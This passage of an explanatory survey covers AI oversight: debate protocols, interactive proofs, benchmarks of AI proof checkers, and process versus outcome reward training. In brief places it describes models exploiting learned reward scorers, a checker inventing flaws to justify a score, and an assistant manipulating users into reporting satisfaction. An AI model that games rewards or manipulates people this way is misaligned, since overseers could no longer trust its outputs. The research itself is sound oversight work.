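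Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes a limit on their effect: if no probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kε, for some constant K. The number of human answers needed grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to a single disputed question.

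### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims, so that nobody has to write out the whole argument. One system, the prover, splits a claim into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probabilities that they are true, including how they depend on one another. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. The process repeats until a person judges the last subclaim.

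Each round compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. If the two differ and the prover correctly named the direction of the error, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. The possible gains grow each round, so an honest prover that catches the estimator late can still recover its earlier losses.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being true, while the whole argument has none. A prover that can't find the flaw will usually pick a true step, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point, and will gain almost nothing. Under the old rules, not knowing where the flaw was cost the attacker the debate. Now it costs the prover. (The theorem itself requires splits into a few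 subclaims at a time, because the estimator's computing cost contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.)

The paper proves two guarantees. First, for every prover, some estimator with limited extra computing power keeps the prover's average score close to what its share of right answers would earn. Second, an honest prover earns a guaranteed minimum score against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and its splits are stable. Training that reaches the right equilibrium, in which the estimator gives its best response to the prover, would therefore produce a prover that answers almost all questions correctly.

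A split is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's truth value with probability at most ε, however the changes are correlated, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning ten of those 40 at random gives each of them a 1/4 chance of being overturned but always removes the majority, so ρ is 4. A 100-step proof is much less stable. Overturning one step at random gives each step a 1% chance of being overturned but always invalidates the proof, so ρ is 100.

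Repeatedly splitting the proof in half doesn't help. Each split has ρ = 2, and over seven rounds these multiply to 128. The number of debates a developer needs before seeing a useful training signal grows in the same way, so a proof takes about as many debates as it has steps.

Without stability, an estimator can cast doubt on a sound argument as easily as on a false one, so the prover loses even when the argument is sound. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, but it still doesn't reward false ones. Its guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't certify any particular verdict. The proof that a good estimator exists uses a procedure that needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training also finds one.

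The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected paper is dated July 2026, thirteen months after the original.

### Proofs, experiments and judgement

Doubly-efficient debate suits mathematics best, because a trained person can tell whether each step of a detailed enough proof is valid. But if the proof is detailed enough to write in Lean, the kernel can check every step and no debate is needed. Debate would be more useful for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, where "clearly" may stand for a page of work. There the attacker may not be able to settle each step, and prover-estimator debate can't help because these proofs lack stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for less precise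 ones.

Stability is more plausible for empirical questions that many studies have addressed. It fails when the answer depends entirely on one instrument or assumption. In the diet example from the first section, if nobody recorded income, neither debater can show the judge whether it explains the result. The drug example is also easier than it looks, because the question is only whether most studies support the drug. To decide whether the drug works, the judge would also have to allow for mistakes that the studies share.

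For questions of judgement, the difficulty is how the theory defines a correct answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), like much of this work, represents human judgement as an oracle, a function that returns a fixed yes or no to each question and is right by definition. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether readers find a paragraph clear, but not for the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement errs systematically. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open what happens when the judge errs on some of the questions.

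### Questioning a single system

Debate also needs two equally able systems, one of which argues for the truth, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that this may be unrealistic. An older alternative is the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier asks one powerful prover questions, often chosen at random. Interactive proofs can also solve any problem in PSPACE, so a single system is limited to NP only if the judge just reads its argument. But the standard results don't hold when the computation has to consult a black box such as human judgement.

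*How to Avoid Debate* gives single-prover proofs that do allow a black box, under either of two conditions. The first is that the conclusion would stay the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers were wrong. This resembles stability, and a proof that depends on every step fails both. The second is that the answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials differ on most inputs, so a lie about one answer forces lies about many others, and a random check is likely to find one. There is no obvious reason why human judgements would have this form.

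Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a language model and sometimes makes mistakes. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be a lower limit on the chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

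The person rejects the claim at the first failed check. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by one over this limit, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model says. If the person has time for enough checks, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, multiplied together across all the checks. The model's explanations may help the person decide what to check next, but they don't count as evidence.

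One example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. A person picks one requirement at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks it against the records. If one of 100 requirements is broken, the chance that a check misses it, q, is 0.99. Reducing δ, the chance of accepting the faulty schedule, to 5% then takes 299 random checks, about three times as many as checking every requirement once, because random picks repeat. If the person also makes a mistake on 2% of checks, the number rises to 305, and a correct schedule is guaranteed only about a 0.2% chance of being accepted. As with the 100-step argument, the error is in one place, so most checks miss it.

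Some problems have tests that a false claim is less likely to pass. To check a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers), the person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, wherever the error is. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five such tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. With the same total effort, multiplying the matrices directly guarantees only that a wrong product is accepted at most 6.2% of the time, which misses the 5% target.

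These figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet the target too. The study had no human participants, so it did not measure how reliably people perform either task. An overseer would also need to know q for the claim being judged, and nobody has a quick test that every false diet study would fail half the time.

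## Tests with known errors, from factual questions to olympiad proofs

Measuring a checker's false acceptance rate requires knowing which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore build tests from answers in which experts have already marked the errors, and the checker judges those answers without seeing the marks.

### Facts

For factual questions, an answer key is enough. Gorbett and Jana, who measured how improbable one model's answer was according to a second model, also looked at whether the second model has to be stronger. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it didn't. A gap of 6 points in accuracy between the two models worked as well as a gap of 47, and the best results came from models of the same size but different families. OLMo-7B's own uncertainty was useless for spotting its errors, rating a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one only 50.3% of the time. Qwen-7B's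 probabilities did so 89.6% of the time. (Models of the same size don't necessarily know the same amount. Qwen-7B answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo-7B 56%.)

A stronger checker did help on TriviaQA, where models answer trivia questions in their own words. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 78% of the time, compared with 59% for pairs with a small gap. For Mistral-7B checked by Qwen-7B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other, the figure was 42%, which is worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models of similar size may have the same gaps in knowledge. Multiple choice is probably easier to check because a checker can doubt an answer just by preferring another listed option.

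On school arithmetic problems, the second model's probabilities were right only 62% of the time. Having it solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers raised this to 90% but took more computation. All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and the question sets are several years old, so the pattern may not hold for current systems.

### Finding the first wrong step

Testing checkers on derivations requires experts to mark individual steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions that twelve openly available models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. A checker has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count because their correctness is often debatable. If a solver wrongly finds x = 2 instead of 3 and then correctly doubles it to 4,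 experts could reasonably disagree about whether to mark the doubling as wrong.

The experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated over solutions to problems they weren't sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. If no three of the five agreed, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of the solutions overall.

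| Problem set | Solutions with a right final answer that contain a wrong step | Flawed solutions on which the first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% | 47.8% |

Every solution counted in the middle column has a correct final answer, so on the hardest set, about half the solutions that outcome supervision rewarded would have flawed derivations. Some of those flaws are minor, since Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error. The last column shows that the experts also had more trouble agreeing on where the first error was as the problems got harder.

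### Olympiad solutions from strong models

*Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, uses 80 recent problems from ten olympiad-level competitions. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 200 solutions. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. They marked a step wrong if it was false, lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier mistake.

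They judged 1,080 of the steps right, so a checker that approved everything would agree with them 58% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of right steps that the checker accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects. With s and f as before, it is

(s + 1 − f) / 2.

Approving everything scores 50%. A related measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the same two shares:

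2s(1 − f) / (s + 1 − f).

Balanced F1 is low whenever a checker accepts few of the right steps or rejects few of the wrong ones, and approving everything scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 54.3 and a balanced F1 of 18.4, which together imply that it accepted about 98% of right steps and 90% of wrong ones. Other weak checkers also marked nearly every step correct. Even Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open models, approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at one point and then treated it as true everywhere.

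GPT-5 was the best checker, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5 on steps and 89.7 on whole solutions. When it had to name the first wrong step, its score fell to 70.6. On that task, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Such models usually learn whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, rather than whether it is valid. But Hard2Verify also has harder problems, more proofs and solutions written by stronger models, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the drop.

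Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions (5.6%) were entirely correct. Solutions in the test averaged about nine steps. If errors were independent, fewer than 1% of nine-step solutions would be correct at that rate. Errors cluster, partly because a step that relies on a mistake also counts as wrong, so the actual share was higher. If a checker accepted 90% of correct solutions and 10% of flawed ones, which is roughly GPT-5's level, and 5.6% of all solutions were correct, only about 35% of those it accepted would be correct. GPT-5 might do somewhat better than this on Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, because their errors were the easiest to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, including for Gemini itself.

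Giving a checker more time to reason helped more than asking it repeatedly. gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 on individual steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as sixteen quick verdicts was hardly better than a single verdict.

### What newer models catch

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, eight times on each of these olympiad solutions and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but it also produces more false alarms than a majority vote would.

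Barkallah and colleagues reduced the false alarms by having the model rewrite each proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check them one at a time. With eight runs, this flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof than checking the original text. In one case, a solution had shown that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma wrongly took this to mean that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The error was easier to see once the lemma appeared next to the exact statement it relied on.

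University-level proofs are still difficult for checkers. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 888 AI-written proofs for problems from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. Experts read each proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The last column of the table gives s/f, the factor by which a checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid.

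| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | s/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 |

If half of the candidate proofs were valid, 75% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be valid, compared with 61% of those Claude Opus 4.8 accepted. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a checking model gave inconsistent verdicts, so both models would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

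GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 make opposite kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a real gap. On 31 problems used to test both proving and checking, models that were better at proving tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones, so skill at proving was a poor predictor of overall skill at checking.

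Checkers do better on errors from weaker models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, tested GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad-style proofs written by GPT-4o, a much older model. GPT-5.4 correctly said whether a proof was valid 88% of the time, but identified the exact first wrong step, or correctly said there was none, only 72% of the time. Splitting the proofs into small inferences and checking some of them in Lean raised these figures to 94% and 81%. When they relaxed the requirement that the Lean statement match the original claim, the second figure fell to 71%, slightly below GPT-5.4's score when judging proofs directly.

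Tests on research-level proofs are small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a step-by-step checker that caught all 10 invalid proofs in a set of 21 and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. This is encouraging, but a checker that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 10. Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written research proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. The model found 54% of the errors in one run on the original text and 66% when it used modules.

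These results supersede the 2025 finding that only a few of the largest models could check olympiad solutions well. However, small open models still tend to approve too much. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of only 33.4 on Hard2Verify, even after researchers adjusted its internal activations to improve its checking. Some much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, have the same problem with more advanced mathematics.

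### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A checker can also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if its explanation matched the experts', its score fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. A correct verdict with a wrong explanation helps neither someone repairing the proof nor the attacker in a debate, who has to lead the judge to the flaw.

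*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checkers could say if a solution was flawed and then, as a separate task, name the error. The solutions covered medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts confirmed which solutions were right and, for most of the flawed ones, marked or described the error. On science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at saying whether a solution was flawed but worse at naming the error.

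The best model named the expert-identified error in 80% of flawed medical answers, and a single clinician did so in 34%. A single clinician is a weak baseline, because several clinicians had worked together on the reference judgments. On a separate set of surgery answers, a majority of three clinicians identified 85% of the errors and the best model 82%. In Lojban, the human expert did better than every model except o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

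Flaws were especially hard to find in arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In one programming task, models and human experts had to find the flaw in an argument about whether a program worked. When the conclusion could be right or wrong, the best model found the flaw 77% of the time and the experts 60%. When Recchia and colleagues used only arguments with the right conclusion, such as one that was right about a program being broken but wrong about which line was at fault, the figures fell to 40% and 26%. Some of this drop may come from disagreement about the main flaw, since the experts often described it differently.

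These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher. The errors also came from different sources. In medicine, models had made the mistakes on their own. In science, experts wrote the flawed solutions. In mathematics, Recchia and colleagues prompted models to insert the flaws, and they warn that a deceptive model, or one trained to win debates, might make different kinds of errors.

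### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys are also less reliable at expert level. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions gathered from specialists in many fields. Later in 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% (±3.7 points) had answers that conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

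The exam's makers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, so the error rate depends partly on how much agreement a reviewer requires before calling an answer wrong.

How the makers selected questions probably made the problem worse. They kept only questions that leading models failed, but a model can fail a question because the answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. If the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950, only 95 of those remain. If the models never match a wrong key, all 50 bad questions remain too. Selection alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 34%.

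Wrong keys matter more as models improve. In early 2025 the best score on the exam was about 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. If 18% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score at most 82%, and a higher score would mean it had reproduced some of the errors. Nobody has shown that the other subjects have as many errors as chemistry and biology, so the ceiling may be higher.

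The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. Refining an answer key this way can remove only the errors that somebody notices.

Expert labels on mathematics can be wrong too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests whether AI systems translate textbook theorems faithfully into Lean. Lean showed that a majority of the human reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) audited three such test sets, partly by numerical calculation, and found defective statements labelled "correct" in all three. The audit also accepted three statements labelled "incorrect" in one set, and expert reviewers decided that two of them were correct.

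### Errors that nobody has marked

These tests contain only errors that somebody has already found. A researcher who built one from published mathematics in 1995 would have labeled Voevodsky's false lemma as correct.

Errors that experts miss can even make the better checker look worse. Suppose 100 proofs are flawed, but experts find the flaws in only 80 and label the other 20 valid. A checker that misses the same flaws as the experts rejects the 80 and accepts the 20, so it gets a perfect score despite a real false acceptance rate of 20%. A checker that correctly rejects all 100 appears to have raised 20 false alarms.

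Barkallah and colleagues face this problem with a set of 100 mathematics papers whose authors had disclosed 109 errors. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of those errors in eight runs and raised several objections per paper that matched none of them. Some of those objections may point to real errors that the authors never noticed or disclosed.

Test builders also tend to remove disputed cases. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which too few experts agreed, and Barkallah and colleagues kept only research proofs that received similar verdicts from all the referees. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the cases where an overseer most needs help.

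Two people who read the same proofs separately can roughly estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose the first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reader found half of the errors that the first found, so the second reader's 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be 60. Together they found 50, leaving about 10. But if the same errors are hard for both readers to find, the estimate will be too low.

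Comparing AI checkers with each other has a similar limitation. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had openly available models check solutions step by step and either certify an answer or decline to give one. On GPQA, in the strongest set-up, certified answers matched the key 31 percentage points more often than unchecked ones, but the system answered only 35% of the time. The steps had no expert labels, and pairs of checking models agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. (Two checkers that each approve 90% of steps at random will agree 82% of the time, so raw agreement can be high by chance alone.) Even close agreement would not have shown that the checkers were right, because checkers with the same blind spot miss the same errors.

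## Training experiments: rewarding the answer, the steps or the judge's approval

A model graded only against an answer key gets full marks for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. To measure how often this happens, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). One version learned only from whether its final answers matched the key, while another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote on the final answer or a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) selected the one to submit.

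| Model trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right final answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

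The two kinds of training gave almost the same share of wrong final answers, but training on final answers produced many more correct answers that were reached through wrong steps. In one problem, somebody uses six face masks a day, and the model had to work out how many they use in two days. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

To train the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The outcome reward model did nearly as well without them. It was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics,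 where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other domains a bad step can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

The figures for wrong steps are rough. The 12.4% is an average over two raters. It would be 2.1% if both had to object and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

### Why a later experiment favoured step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for step labels on MATH, the harder set of competition problems. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Labellers mostly saw solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions, so labelling them improves it more than labelling obvious failures.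 In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as effective.

The reward models then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model chose a right answer 78.2% of the time, the outcome reward model 72.4%, and a majority vote 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model chose a right answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

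The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical ones. The large process reward model labelled the steps in place of humans. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every training set size. Outcome labels from the large model worked better than those from the answer key, because checking only the final answer had counted some solutions with faulty reasoning as correct.

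Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the earlier experiment mainly to scale. They had about 80 times as many step labels, and their results suggest that a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. Step labels are probably also more valuable on harder problems. If nearly every ten-step solution contains an error, labeling the whole solution wrong gives the reward model very little information. Marking step seven as the first error locates the mistake and confirms that the first six steps were sound.

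Another difference, more important for oversight, is that Lightman and colleagues used reward models only to choose among finished solutions, and graded the choices by final answer. Their experiment shows that step labels help a system find right answers. The evidence that process supervision leads to sounder reasoning is in the last column of Uesato's table, which is based on a much smaller sample.

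### Step labels without people

Human labelling is too slow to scale to difficult work. Experts needed about 16 minutes per step to label the olympiad solutions in *Hard2Verify*, and at that rate 800,000 labels would take more than 200,000 hours. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with sampling (Monte Carlo estimation).

Suppose a problem's answer is 12 and a model has written the first three steps of a solution. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution eight times, and six of the endings reach 12. The third step gets a soft score of 6/8, or 0.75. Under the simpler hard label, it counts as good because at least one ending reached 12. If the completer then writes eight new endings after the fourth step and none reaches 12, the fourth step counts as bad.

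This produced labels for about 440,000 solutions without any human marking. When a reward model trained on these labels chose among 256 solutions to each MATH problem from a 70-billion-parameter model, 44.5% of its choices were correct, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. Using its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while outcome rewards raised it to 31.3%.

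But the score measures whether the completer can still reach the right answer, which is sometimes possible after an invalid step. Suppose a solution simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The method is invalid, but because 1/4 is correct, every continuation may reach the right answer and the step may score 1.

Valid steps can also be labelled bad. If the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a valid step, all eight attempts will fail about 66% of the time, and the step will get a bad label. Drawing more continuations makes this error less likely but increases the chance that a false step is labelled good. If a completer recovers from a false step 20% of the time, at least one of four continuations succeeds 59% of the time, and at least one of eight succeeds 83% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared hard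 labels with human judgements of 160 arithmetic steps. Agreement reached 86% with four continuations, then declined as they added more.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search to reduce the number of continuations needed, without changing what the labels measure. It tests the middle of a solution first, then searches whichever half contains the first error. For a 16-step solution with eight continuations per test, this takes about 32 continuations instead of 128.

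It also still needs an answer key, since someone must know that the answer is 12 before any continuation can count as a success. A proof has no such answer to compare, because the statement to be proved is given at the start and every continuation can end with the claim that it has been proved.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much this hurts performance. They trained the same kind of 7-billion-parameter process reward model separately on Monte Carlo labels, on labels from a larger model that read each step, and on the human labels from the 2023 experiment. They then had each model choose the best of eight solutions, grading its choice on the final answer, and find the first wrong step in solutions from ProcessBench, the expert-marked set.

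| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers when choosing from eight | ProcessBench score (F1) | First error found in flawed olympiad-level solutions (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.1% |
| Model reading each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 29.8% |

The order of the three checkers reverses between the two tests, so a developer who went by final answers would have picked the one that was worst at finding errors. A checker that rejects solutions for bad reasoning will sometimes reject one with a right answer, which lowers its score when only the answer counts. The differences in final-answer scores are small, though, and a plain majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%.

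Many developers had apparently done that. Zhang and colleagues examined several publicly available process reward models, and four of them gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so these models had largely become outcome reward models. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a flawed step, a model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

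Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the model reader agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a checker trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on the model reader's full set. According to Venktesh V and colleagues, the AutoCV method first trains an outcome reward model, then treats a sharp drop in that model's confidence after a step as a sign that the step is flawed. This avoids sampling continuations, but it still relies on a prediction about the final answer.

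### Why rewards for final answers won

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an influential training run that used no process reward model. A model called R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. It wrote 16 responses to each question and earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

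DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored answers or steps, because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. Reward models also need retraining as the model being trained changes, which takes computing power and complicates training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites two more reasons from DeepSeek's report: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is right.

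*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the objection more precise. Checking final answers by rule had removed the learned scorer and much of what a model could exploit, but a process reward model puts a learned scorer back at every step. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that process reward models help identify which steps deserve credit during training, but warns against using their scores as the main reward, because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates.

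This is a strong argument for rewarding answers when a reliable key exists. Lightman's experiment doesn't contradict it, because choosing among finished solutions puts much less pressure on a checker than thousands of training steps do. But the reward doesn't favour reasoning that people can follow. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. DeepSeek rewarded its next model for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

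### When the task is to write a proof

Training on final answers didn't produce reliable proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained this way often wrote invalid proofs and also accepted invalid proofs with obvious flaws. Since no key could score a proof, DeepSeek went back to a learned checker. (Zhihong Shao had also worked on the Monte Carlo labels.)

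This checker writes a critique and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs for competition problems, and the checker received more reward the closer its score came to theirs. If the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 and the checker gave it 1, the reward was 0.5.

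That let a checker give a flawed proof the right score, invent a flaw to justify it and still earn full reward. This is the same problem as the face masks, but in the checker. DeepSeek was supervising it by its verdict, and a right verdict can rest on bad reasoning. So the team trained a second checker to grade critiques, using mathematicians' judgements of whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first checker's reward by this grade. The average grade of the first checker's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the second checker assigned those grades, so part of the gain could come from critiques that it grades more highly but that are no better.

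DeepSeek next trained a model to write proofs and assess them. If R is the checker's score for the proof and Z measures the quality of the self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

0.76R + 0.24Z.

Z is high when the model's score for its own proof matches the checker's and the second checker gives the model's analysis a good grade. Suppose the checker finds a fatal flaw in a proof, so R = 0. If the model declares the proof perfect, it earns nothing. If it gives itself 0 and correctly explains the flaw, it earns 0.24. This rewards honesty about a failed proof, but a proof with a flaw the checker misses can still earn the full 1.

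As the proofs improved, people found it harder to find and label their errors. The team therefore had the checker analyse each new proof many times and the second checker review every analysis that reported a flaw. A proof received a low score if the second checker confirmed enough of the analyses giving that score, and a score of 1 if the checkers found no legitimate flaw. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they give no figure.

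The procedure relies on repeated analyses to catch subtle flaws, but analyses by one checker share its blind spots. If the checker hasn't learned that a theorem requires some condition, every analysis may miss the same error, and the flawed proof then enters the training data labeled as correct.

The best evidence that the method works comes from mathematicians' grades rather than the checker's own scores. Mathematicians graded the final proofs for three competitions. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 analyses. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own work. At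 this level, training against a learned checker produced proofs that also satisfied people. However, competition problems are known to have short solutions, and mathematicians agree closely on how to grade them.

### Training the checkers that came next

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to train smaller proof checkers with less human work. Three models judged each proof five times in total, and the team kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. People then audited samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model. They accepted 18 of the 30 combinations they audited, and in those 18, their verdicts matched the models' 94.3% of the time. The audit took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling all of the roughly 20,000 proofs by hand.

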